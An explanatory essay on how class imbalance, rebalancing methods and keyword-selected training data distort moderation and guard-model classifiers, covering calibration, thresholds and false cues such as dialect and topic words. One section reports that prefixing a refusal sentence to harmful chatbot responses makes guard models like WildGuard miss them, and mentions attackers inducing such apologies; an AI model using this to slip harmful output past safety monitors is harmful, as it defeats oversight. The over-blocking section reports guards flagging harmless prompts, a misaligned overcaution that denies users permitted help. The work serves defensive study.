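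For example, suppose 20,000 of a million messages contain a certain keyword. A quarter of those are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the other 980,000. A developer labels all the keyword messages and 20,000 of the others. The labeled set is 12.8% harmful, although only 1% of all messages are. A classifier trained on this set will correctly score a typical keyword message at 0.25, but applying the formula would lower that score to about 0.02.

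This depends on the classifier having enough examples of every kind of text. Zadrozny tested it on records of adults, sampling people under 30 nine times as often as older people for the training data. As the training data grew, logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted features) came closer to its results with unbiased samples, while naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent, got worse. Collecting more data through a search doesn't help with texts that the search never returns.

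Hard negatives cause an error in the same direction. Suppose 90% of harmful messages sound alarming, while only 1% of safe messages in traffic do. A developer builds a training set that is half harmful and half safe, choosing the safe messages so that 75% of them sound alarming, close to the share in HaloGuard's data. A classifier that used only tone would give alarming messages a score of 0.55. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula would convert that score to a 1.2% chance of harm, but the true chance is 48%. Real classifiers use much more than tone, so the error would usually be smaller.

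Written and generated examples are the hardest case, because the harmful texts come from one process and the safe ones often come from another. Selection then depends on both label and content, and Zadrozny concludes that nobody can recover the correct relationship between the two from such a sample without information about what controlled the selection. The classifier may also learn false cues, such as the generator's style. Even a random sample can violate the assumption if it contains few harmful texts. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of examples of a rare class may look quite different from later ones.

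### What each method changes in training

Developers often change the ratio again after collecting their data, hoping to stop the model from ignoring the rare class. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total loss across all the texts. The loss for each text is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If 1% of the texts are harmful, a model can reach a low total by giving every text a low probability of being harmful. The methods in the table all make harmful texts count for more.

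| Method | What changes | Effect on the scores of a model that fits well |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Drops safe examples | Raises them, as if harm were more common |
| Oversampling | Repeats harmful examples | The same |
| Class-weighted loss | Multiplies the loss on harmful examples | The same |
| Focal loss | Shrinks the loss on examples the model already gets right | Pulls them towards 0.5 |
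| Logit adjustment after training | Adds a constant to the finished model's log-odds | Moves the threshold and nothing else |
| Logit adjustment during training | Builds the same constant into the loss | Raises them, as if the classes were balanced |

The usual formula for a class's weight divides the total number of examples by the number of classes times the number of examples in that class. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) applies it to 72,771 texts, of which 13,097 are toxic. Each toxic text gets a weight of 2.78 and each non-toxic one 0.61, so both classes carry the same total weight. A model that fits the weighted data well scores texts as if half of them were toxic. A text it scores at 0.5 therefore has an 18% chance of being toxic, which is the toxic share of the dataset.

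Repeating a text five times adds its loss five times, so oversampling has the same average effect as a weight of five. Unlike weighting, copying can make test results misleading. If developers oversample before they split the data into training and test sets, copies of the same harmful message can end up in both sets, and the classifier can score well by memorising them. The same problem arises with SMOTE, a popular form of oversampling that creates new examples at random points between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) drew 300 applications of SMOTE at random and estimate that 37% of all applications resample before splitting. For text, SMOTE works only on numerical representations, because there is no midpoint between two sentences.

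*Focal loss* multiplies the ordinary loss by (1−s)^γ, where s is the probability the model gave to the correct label and γ is usually 2. A safe text that the model gives a 90% probability of being safe keeps 1% of its loss, while one given a 10% probability keeps 81%. Since most safe texts are easy to classify, their total influence on training falls sharply. However, the resulting scores are no longer probabilities, even with unlimited data. With γ at 2 and no class weights, the loss is lowest when a text with a 0.3% chance of being harmful scores about 0.1. In preliminary experiments for *MUTEX* (2026), which detects toxic words in Urdu, focal loss reached an F1 of 59.4% and class weights 60.0%, too small a difference to show which works better.

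Logit adjustment changes a model's raw output for each class, called a logit, before software converts the outputs into probabilities. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to derive the adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit. If 1% of the training examples are harmful, this raises the harmful class's logit by 4.6 relative to the safe class's, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives two versions of the method and a setting that controls the adjustment's strength.

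Using two of these methods together can correct twice for the same imbalance. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an experiment on images in 100 classes, where the most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. Overall accuracy was 45.8% with resampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4% but lowered it on the common classes to 48.7%, from above 60% with either method alone. A moderation developer can correct twice without noticing, for example by giving harmful examples a weight of 10 in a set that is already half harmful. This trains the model as if 91% of texts were harmful, so q in the formula has to be 91% too.

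### When the order of texts changes

With plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit it, resampling and weighting don't change how a classifier ranks texts from most to least likely to be harmful. Maloof found this in practice in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, where resampling, moving the threshold and changing the assumed penalties for errors all produced classifiers on the same curve of recall against false positive rate. Real training departs from the ideal in several ways, some of which help the classifier and some of which harm it.

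A model with limited capacity can't fit every example, and how the examples are weighted influences where it makes mistakes. Older algorithms can also fail completely. Elkan argues that the class ratio has little effect on how standard methods grow a decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of questions, but a large effect on pruning, which removes branches that don't seem to help. If harmful examples are rare enough, pruning may leave a single branch that labels everything safe.

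Class weights can have little lasting effect on large neural networks, because these networks can fit the whole training set. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it faded, and for most ratios the final models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it no longer has to trade mistakes on one class against mistakes on the other. Penalising large internal weights, a common way to limit overfitting, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that a weighted loss made no difference in the end on imbalanced images.

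One of the networks was BERT, the kind of language model that many moderation classifiers use, trained here to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally train it for three or four passes over the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Class weights will therefore still influence a classifier trained for the usual time, but how much depends on when training stopped. The formula corrects for the full effect, so it may correct too much. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) suggests replacing the nominal training share with the model's average prediction, a change that raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two imbalanced image collections.

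Removing examples has a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton dropped part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss didn't undo this. Undersampling also discards information. Balancing a set that is 1% harmful keeps only about one in 99 safe texts, and the rest are the ordinary messages that cause most of a deployed classifier's false positives.

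Oversampling keeps all the safe texts, but in the same set each harmful one would appear 99 times per pass. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) warns that a model may overfit when trained repeatedly on identical rare examples. A moderation classifier could then recognise particular messages from the training set but miss new ones with the same request.

Repeating harmful examples can help when training is short. Networks learn from small batches, and if 0.1% of texts are harmful, 97% of batches of 32 contain no harmful text. If repetition raises the share to 20%, nearly every batch contains several. A developer who can train for only a few passes may get a better ranking with repetition, even if longer training would have reached the same point without it.

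### Six strategies on one set of chatbot responses

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared such methods on guard models. They collected about 6,000 prompts from four public sources, had seven open models answer each one, and counted a prompt-response pair as harmful if the response complied with a malicious request. A language model labeled the pairs after they had checked its labels against those of two people. Of the 41,944 pairs, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful.

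In the same corpus, 53% of prompts are labeled malicious. Most of the gap between the prompt and response labels arises because the models answered malicious prompts safely. Some of the labels also differ in meaning, because two of the sources count attempts to override a chatbot's instructions as malicious, though these may not ask for anything harmful. The corpus would give a prompt classifier nearly balanced training classes, but a response classifier would have 26 safe examples for every harmful one.

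The harmful share also depends on which chatbot answers, ranging from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model. Switching from that Qwen model to that Gemma model would more than quadruple the odds of a harmful response, even if users typed the same things. The switch might also change what harmful responses look like, so the formula could account for only part of the difference.

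The researchers set aside 34,946 pairs for training, 3.68% of them harmful, and used 5,236 of these as a validation set to choose between strategies. They tried plain training, weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, oversampling combined with weights, and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share to 20%. About 1,090 harmful pairs were left to learn from, so oversampling repeated each one six or seven times, while undersampling discarded about 85% of the safe pairs.

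For each of five classifiers, they chose the strategy with the highest recall on the validation set, using F1 to decide between strategies whose recall was within 0.02. They set each threshold to maximise F1 on the same set. The table gives results on 6,998 test pairs, where each classifier read both the prompt and the response.

| Classifier | Selected strategy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
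|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 74.9% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 0.885 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Plain training | 64.4% | 75.5% | 69.5% | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 61.3% | 75.1% | 67.5% | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 57.6% | 75.9% | 65.5% | 0.685 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 60.3% | 71.5% | 65.4% | 0.706 |

Across the five classifiers, four different strategies gave the best results. Plain training produced the second-highest F1, although the researchers say that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well under such imbalance. Llama Guard scored highest with weighted loss, but its lead can't be credited to that strategy because each row of the results table differs in both model and strategy. The paper gives no scores for the rejected strategies, so the winning margins are unknown.

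The margins may well have been small. The validation set held roughly 190 harmful pairs, so a difference of 0.02 in recall is about four pairs, and another random split could have produced different winners. Recall is also a doubtful basis for the choice, because rebalancing raises the scores, and so raises recall at any fixed threshold, even if the model gets no better at telling harmful pairs from safe ones. Average precision would have shown which strategy produced the best ranking of the pairs.

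### The dispute over rebalancing

The best-documented case against rebalancing comes from medicine, where doctors act on the predicted probability itself. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant. They trained models on data from 2,695 patients, 19% of whom had cancer, using either the original data or data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. When tested on 674 other patients, all the models ranked patients about equally well, scoring a patient with cancer above one without it about 79% to 80% of the time.

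Rebalancing raised recall at a threshold of 0.5 from about 30% to around 70%. But lowering the threshold to 0.19, the proportion of cancers in the training data, gave similar results for the model trained without rebalancing. The rebalanced models also greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. If doctors had referred patients at an estimated risk of 30% or more, using those models would have been worse than referring nobody, given how that threshold weighs missed cancers against unnecessary referrals.

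The researchers then simulated 24 situations, with 2,000 runs of each. They measured how far a model's log-odds had to move, on average, to be right on new data. The formula from the start of this section predicts that this distance is the logarithm of p/(1−p) when the training data is balanced.

| Data | Share of cases | Predicted shift in log-odds | Measured shift after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
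| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The agreement is close, so most of the damage was prior shift, and adjusting one number on the original data almost always removed it. But rebalancing never improved the typical ranking, and undersampling often made it worse. The simulation design made this result more likely, because van den Goorbergh and colleagues generated the outcomes from the same kind of equation that they fitted, and a model that can represent the true relationship exactly gains little from weights.

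Later studies extend the finding to other models. *Tipping the Balance* repeated a range of published clinical prediction tasks and found at best negligible changes in ranking, often with much worse calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested collections of decision trees on five datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates. SMOTE increased the error by 0.009. Undersampling increased it from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common examples for each rare one. Liu attributes the undersampling result mainly to the small training sets it leaves. However, Liu also reports that the prior-shift correction repairs the calibration, which suggests that the changed ratio was a large part of the cause. The correction did not work for SMOTE, because its invented examples change what the rare class looks like.

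Intharah and colleagues found that new versions of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner in the papers that proposed them. Independent studies found smaller gains when the comparison used a strong model and a tuned threshold. The reviewers conclude that researchers should test any new method of this kind against class weights and a tuned threshold, and also report calibration.

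Some evidence does favor resampling. In *Restoring balance* (2024), Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues derived exact formulas for how well linear classifiers handle new data when each example has very many features. They found that combining undersampling and oversampling improves performance, and their experiments on real data and deeper networks supported this. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017), oversampling to full balance always gave the best results on images of handwritten digits with an imbalance of 1,000 to 1. *Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (2022) reports that full balance is rarely best and that 70 to 80 rare examples per 100 common ones often work better.

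Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The partial-resampling result is about classification accuracy, which can rise when a method merely moves the effective threshold. Studies that find no benefit usually measure how well a classifier ranks examples separately from where its threshold is set. This is the fairer test because the threshold can be moved without retraining. But these studies mostly use simple models or tabular data, and a network trained briefly on a few hundred harmful texts may behave differently.

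For a moderation classifier, training without rebalancing and choosing the threshold on real traffic is a sensible starting point. Rebalancing is worth trying when harmful examples are very few or training is short, and worth keeping if it improves average precision on a random sample. Searching for new harmful examples is still useful, because they add information that copies of existing examples don't.

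### Correcting scores and resetting thresholds

If selection depended only on the label, developers can apply the formula directly, but they need to know p. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to estimate p from unlabelled traffic, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps. Developers start with the training share as a guess for p. They correct every score using that guess, then take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess. They repeat the correction and averaging until the guess stops changing.

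Suppose a classifier trained on a half-harmful set gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of harmful messages and 10% of safe ones, and 0.1 to all the rest. If 10.8% of traffic scores 0.9, the method's estimates of the harmful share start at 50%, 18.6%, 9.5% and 6.3% and settle at the correct 1%. If 10.5% of safe messages, rather than 10%, scored 0.9, the estimate would settle at 1.6%. Like the correction for flag rates, the method is very sensitive to the false positive rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to reach the right answer only if the classifier was fully calibrated on its training distribution.

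Guard models are often poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public test sets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. WildGuard, the best at judging prompts, had an average calibration error of 14.4%. Its error was 19.8% on ToxicChat's real messages and 6.3% on a set of harmful requests, as one would expect from a model trained on about equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. But the original Llama Guard's error was 11.0% on ToxicChat and 68.1% on the harmful requests, so the training ratio is not the only cause.

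Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, can't correct for prior shift. It divides the log-odds by a constant, which makes all scores more or less extreme but leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. In *Safety-Flag*, it lowered every model's calibration error without changing any predicted labels. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced WildGuard's average calibration error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Platt scaling can shift scores as well as stretch them, so it can correct for a change in the ratio.

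Fitting such a curve requires labelled texts from the traffic itself, sampled at random or with known selection probabilities. The number of harmful texts in the sample limits the curve's accuracy. With 25 harmful texts, the corrected odds could still be about a third too low or half too high. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 25 in a random sample takes about 25,000 labels, but a stratified sample with the right weights needs far fewer. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) proposes estimating the curve and the prevalence together from a small labelled subset, with a margin of error for the prevalence.

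A calibration curve fitted for one platform may not suit another platform or a later version of the classifier. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) tracked Perspective's toxicity scores on three platforms. Many comments scored much lower after an update in May 2022, so the same score then indicated a higher chance of toxicity. Prevalence estimates from uncorrected scores were far too high on all three platforms. Developers should therefore refit the curve when they update a classifier or move it to another platform.

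An operator who needs only decisions, not probabilities, can reset the threshold. When harm is rare, controlling false positives takes almost no labelling. To flag about 1% of traffic, the operator can score 10,000 random messages and set the threshold at the 100th highest score. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about ten of those messages are harmful, so the false positive rate will be roughly 0.9% to 1%, give or take 0.2 points for sampling error. People can then label the 100 flagged messages to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on harmful messages below the threshold, which nobody has read.

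The random messages have to come from the real service. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that jailbreak detectors set to flag 5% of curated safe prompts often flagged about 12% to 27% of real users' safe prompts.

Tuning the classification threshold helps some tasks more than others. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) compared 45 classification tasks. Tuning hardly changed F1 when there were fewer than five common examples for each rare one. It raised F1 by an average of 0.12 at ratios between 15 and 40 to one, and by 0.045 beyond 100 to one. It didn't improve F1 on a credit-card fraud dataset with a ratio of 577 to one. Calibration error didn't predict which tasks would benefit, so developers have to try tuning to find out.

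A threshold tuned for F1 also becomes outdated when prevalence changes. In tests on medical images, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that F1 in use could differ from F1 on the development data by as much as 0.46, and by 0.35 even after recalibration. A measure that weights each kind of mistake by its severity was more robust. *Safety-Flag* uses such a measure to compare moderators. It multiplies the false positive rate by the share of safe items, then adds the product of the miss rate, the share of harmful items and the severity of a miss relative to a false positive. By this measure, OLMo-2-7B was best when at most 5% of items were harmful, and Qwen2.5-32B was best in most other conditions.

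All these repairs work only if texts near the top of the scale still get different scores. If 0.1% of texts are harmful, a score of 0.999 from a classifier trained on a balanced set means the text is equally likely to be harmful or safe. Software that rounds scores to two decimals would turn that score, and everything else above 0.995, into 1.00. Storing log-odds avoids the rounding, but it can't help with the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, because nearly all of its scores are at zero or one.

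## False cues that selected examples teach

Correcting scores or resetting a threshold repairs errors that affect every text in the same way, but selection can also cause errors that affect only certain texts. If developers choose examples so that a word, topic, dialect or format is much more common among harmful texts than safe ones, a classifier can lower its training error by treating that feature as a sign of harm. The feature is a false cue if it has little or no connection with harm in real traffic.

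Suppose 5,000 of a million messages are harmful (0.5%), and 1% of both the harmful and the safe messages mention football, so mentioning football has nothing to do with harm. A developer who wants examples of sexist abuse finds 100 messages that mention both football and women, 40 of them harmful, and adds 2,000 random messages. In this training set, football appears in 40 of the 50 harmful messages and 80 of the 2,050 safe ones. A classifier that used only this word would give every message that mentions football a score of 0.33.

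Correcting for the class ratio lowers that score to 0.09, which is still almost 19 times too high. It also lowers the score of all other messages from the correct 0.005 to 0.001. Football messages still rank above everything else, because the correction doesn't change the order. Oversampling and class weights don't help either, since 80% of the harmful texts still mention football.

A classifier would avoid the mistake if it looked for both search terms together, since 40% of the messages that match the search are harmful. But only about 20 training texts mention football without matching the search, so ignoring the difference adds few errors in training.

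### Phrases, symbols and words from another language

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that their model could score the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful on its own. Of the 21 training texts that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful and 4 were safe, so a classifier that labeled every text with the phrase hateful would be right 81% of the time on those texts. If half of all the training texts were hateful, the phrase would multiply the odds that a text was hateful by 4.25, and correcting the class ratio would not change that multiplier. The words that should have mattered were probably harder to learn, because some of the hateful texts contained disguised spellings of them, such as "k1ll" and "D3ath".

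To look for other cues, the team took training texts and removed words or word fragments until the model's score dropped below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. The team judged about 97% of the remaining fragments to be truly unsafe, based on outside moderation services and keyword lists. The rest included full stops that raised the score and long fragments that suggested the model had memorised whole texts. The 97% may be too high, since an outside service trained on similar data could share the same false cues.

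People who tried to make the model fail found more false cues. The model gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. This formatting cue came from mixing sources, since one source supplied much of the hate and also had distinctive punctuation. Words such as "black" also raised the scores for hate and violence.

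A cue that is reliable where developers collected their data can also mislead a classifier used elsewhere. Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned a model on US posts and tested it on Nigerian tweets. It gave very high hate scores to tweets with a Hausa greeting that means "How are you", because one word of the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur. The same base model fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets did not make this mistake. Its average precision on random Nigerian tweets was 22.5%, compared with 0.6% for the version trained on US posts, though the greeting can explain only a little of that gap.

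The choice of communities has a similar effect. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) points out that researchers had sampled more from far-right communities than from far-left ones, so most hate-speech classifiers partly detect a right-wing style of writing. Collecting all the texts within a short period carries the same risk, because they may all be about one event.

### Hate-speech datasets collected by keyword

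Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) provide the clearest evidence that classifiers learn false cues from data collected by search. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, they trained the same simple classifier on six public datasets, one of which was suspiciously easy. It held 16,165 tweets that other researchers had collected with 17 search terms. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained an openly abusive word, which should have made them hard to detect. The classifier still reached an F1 of 80.5%, averaged over the two classes, compared with 70% to 72% on two other datasets collected by topic.

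The team then ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. In a dataset drawn almost at random from Twitter, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse were insults and swear words. In the keyword dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of the sexist tweets in that dataset were about whether women should commentate on football, and it had few ordinary tweets about sport.

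Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 325 of its roughly 350 flags were wrong.

Removing 25 topic words from the dataset would be a minor change if the classifier relied on abusive language. Together with the search terms, those words make up about 0.2% of the dataset's vocabulary or less.

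Instead, it cut F1 from 80.5% to 74.7%. Removing the 17 search terms cut F1 to 76.3%. The search terms had become cues for both classes, with "WomenAgainstFeminism" associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. Both drops understate the problem because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse.

When a few users write most of the hate in a keyword dataset, a classifier can also learn their style or favourite topics instead of learning to recognise hate. In one such dataset, a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets. Two teams gave their classifiers information about users and got good results, but they tested only on that dataset.

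Names of groups are especially likely to become false cues, because people looking for hateful posts search for the names of the groups those posts target. In another of the six datasets, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a third, drawn from Facebook pages on contentious topics, common Arabic first names were associated with abuse.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, object that the six datasets came from different websites, so each site's writing style could explain some of the differences. They drew random and topic-based samples of 20,000 posts from one source, then did the same with a second. The source affected F1 for abusive posts more than the sampling method did. On Wikipedia discussion pages, F1 was 65.6% with random samples and 52.0% with topic-based ones, while on a news-comment platform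 it was 33.7% and 28.9%.

This weakens the general claim that topic-based sampling makes abuse harder to detect, but it does not refute the football result. Razo and Kübler trained and tested on the same kind of sample, so they did not measure how often a classifier flags harmless posts on a topic it has learned to associate with abuse. Their topic-based samples were also only 6% to 9% abusive, compared with 35% in the football dataset, and so contained many harmless posts on each topic.

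False cues are probably one reason hate-speech classifiers do poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, review studies in which F1 fell by about 30 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset. For BERT, the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points. Some of the drop comes from differences in how each team defined hate.

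### Higher flag rates for African American English

Some false cues are tied to dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and compared how often it flagged tweets in two varieties of English. The tweets they compared came from an earlier collection, whose creators had matched tweets' locations with census data to find words typical of different groups. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% language associated with either Black or white Americans. This gave 1.1 million tweets in the first group and 14.5 million in the second. They then repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 tweets from these groups.

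| How the training tweets were collected | Label | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms from a public hate lexicon | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| The same | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Random tweets, plus negative ones with lexicon terms | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| The same | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| 17 search terms, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
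| 17 search terms | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| The same | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Ten keywords and phrases | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The dataset with 17 search terms, in the sixth and seventh rows, taught a classifier to flag football. For the lexicon dataset in the first two rows, Davidson and colleagues trace part of the gap to the search. The lexicon had thousands of terms, but people on Twitter used the ones common in African American English more often than the others, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect.

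The researchers also compared tweets that contained the same word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final -a, which African Americans typically use innocuously. It appeared in 2.25% of the African American English tweets and 0.15% of the others. Among tweets with this word, the lexicon classifier labelled 57.8% of the African American English ones as hate speech and 64.5% of the others, so the gap reversed. If those rates hold for all tweets with the word, the word accounts for about two fifths of the overall gap in hate-speech flags, both for this classifier and for the one trained on random tweets plus lexicon matches.

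Other features of the dialect must matter too. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on random tweets plus lexicon matches labelled 7.4% of those in African American English as hate speech and 2.7% of the others, a wider gap than for tweets in general.

Nobody labelled the tweets in this comparison for abuse, so the flag rates include correct flags as well as mistakes. If one group's tweets contained more abuse, a perfect classifier would flag them more often. Davidson and colleagues had expected the tweets in African American English to contain less racism than the others, because African Americans are often its targets. Their method may also exaggerate the gap, since some of the words that identify the dialect may also be words the classifiers associate with abuse.

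Some of the bias also comes from labellers, and better sampling would not remove that part. According to Razo and Kübler, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues traced the bias to labellers who were insensitive to African American English. The labellers marked fewer of these tweets as abusive when they were prompted to think about the author's dialect and race. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) likewise found that classifiers learn their labellers' stereotypes about marginalised groups.

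According to *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024), Zhou and colleagues tried in 2021 to remove both word and dialect cues by changing the training method and filtering the data, with limited success. The gap may be a different size in today's guard models. Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression on words and short phrases, and thought more sophisticated models could either narrow the gap or widen it.

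### Refusals as proof of safety

Guard models that check a chatbot's replies can learn a false cue for safety. Developers often get their safe replies from models trained to refuse harmful requests, and their harmful replies from models without that training. Nearly every refusal in the training data is then safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the combinations in WildGuardMix, the largely generated dataset behind the guard model WildGuard. It has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts:

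| | Labelled harmful | Labelled unharmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10,651 |
| No refusal | 8,341 | 2,294 |

A response can contain a refusal and still be harmful, for example if it apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. WildGuardMix has no such response among its answers to harmful prompts, so weighting or repeating its harmful examples can't supply any. In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner models, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are harmful.

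Feng and colleagues tested whether guards had learned this shortcut. They took the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardMix's test set and added a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to the beginning of each, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals on every response and counted how often at least one changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals, including a statement that Paris is the capital of France.

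| Guard | Training data | Caught before any change | Lost after a refusal | Lost after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not disclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
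| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not disclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not disclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All the percentages are shares of the 282 responses. WildGuard caught 67.4% of them at first, so a loss of 37.7% means a refusal could undo more than half of its correct verdicts. The control sentences hardly affected it, so the loss wasn't just an effect of adding text. For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, refusals reduced detection only slightly more than the control sentences did.

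The effect grew as the added text became a fuller refusal. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed none of WildGuard's verdicts, "I cannot" changed 4.6%, and the whole sentence changed 21.4%. Adding an apology raised this to 37.7%. WildGuard had therefore learned a cue broader than a single keyword.

WildGuard also classifies whether a response is a refusal. In about 38% of the cases where an added refusal changed the harm verdict, the refusal verdict did not change to match, so in those cases the guard wasn't simply misclassifying the whole response as a refusal. An attacker could exploit this shortcut by persuading a chatbot to apologise before complying, although the researchers added the refusal sentences themselves and did not test such an attack.

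### How easy safe examples lead to over-blocking

Safe examples that are too easy encourage over-blocking, which means refusing or flagging harmless requests. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 of which contain the word "kill", and 1,000 safe prompts about cooking and homework, only one of which contains it. A prompt with the word is then 99% likely to be harmful in this set. In real traffic, people also ask how to kill weeds or a frozen computer program. If 1% of traffic is harmful and 0.5% of safe messages contain the word, the actual probability is about 17%. Correcting for the class ratio would lower the 99% estimate only to 50%.

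XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, measures this problem with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming language. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" After training on WildGuardMix, the paper's guard, LR-Guard, wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts. An earlier guard that writes out its reasoning flagged 4.8%, a difference of only two prompts.

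Islam and colleagues also list the precision and recall of other guards, from which their false positive rates can be calculated. The rate is 3.2% for Llama Guard 3 and 6.8% for the newer Llama Guard 4. But Llama Guard 3 caught only 80% of the harmful prompts in the benchmark, compared with 95.5% for LR-Guard.

A low rate on XSTest may not hold on other datasets. Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. Each cell below gives the share of safe prompts flagged, followed by the share of harmful prompts missed.

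| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.5%; 9.7% | 17.9%; 12.1% | 4.4%; 13.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1%; 6.0% | 6.1%; 13.4% | 5.3%; 9.4% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4%; 27.8% | 6.6%; 37.4% | 1.4%; 14.6% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix, which did well on XSTest, flagged 40.1% of the safe prompts in Aegis 2.0. WildGuardMix contains many safe prompts that sound alarming, much like those in XSTest, so the guard had been trained on similar prompts. The two datasets also follow different policies, and some of the flagged prompts must be ones that one policy forbids and the other allows.

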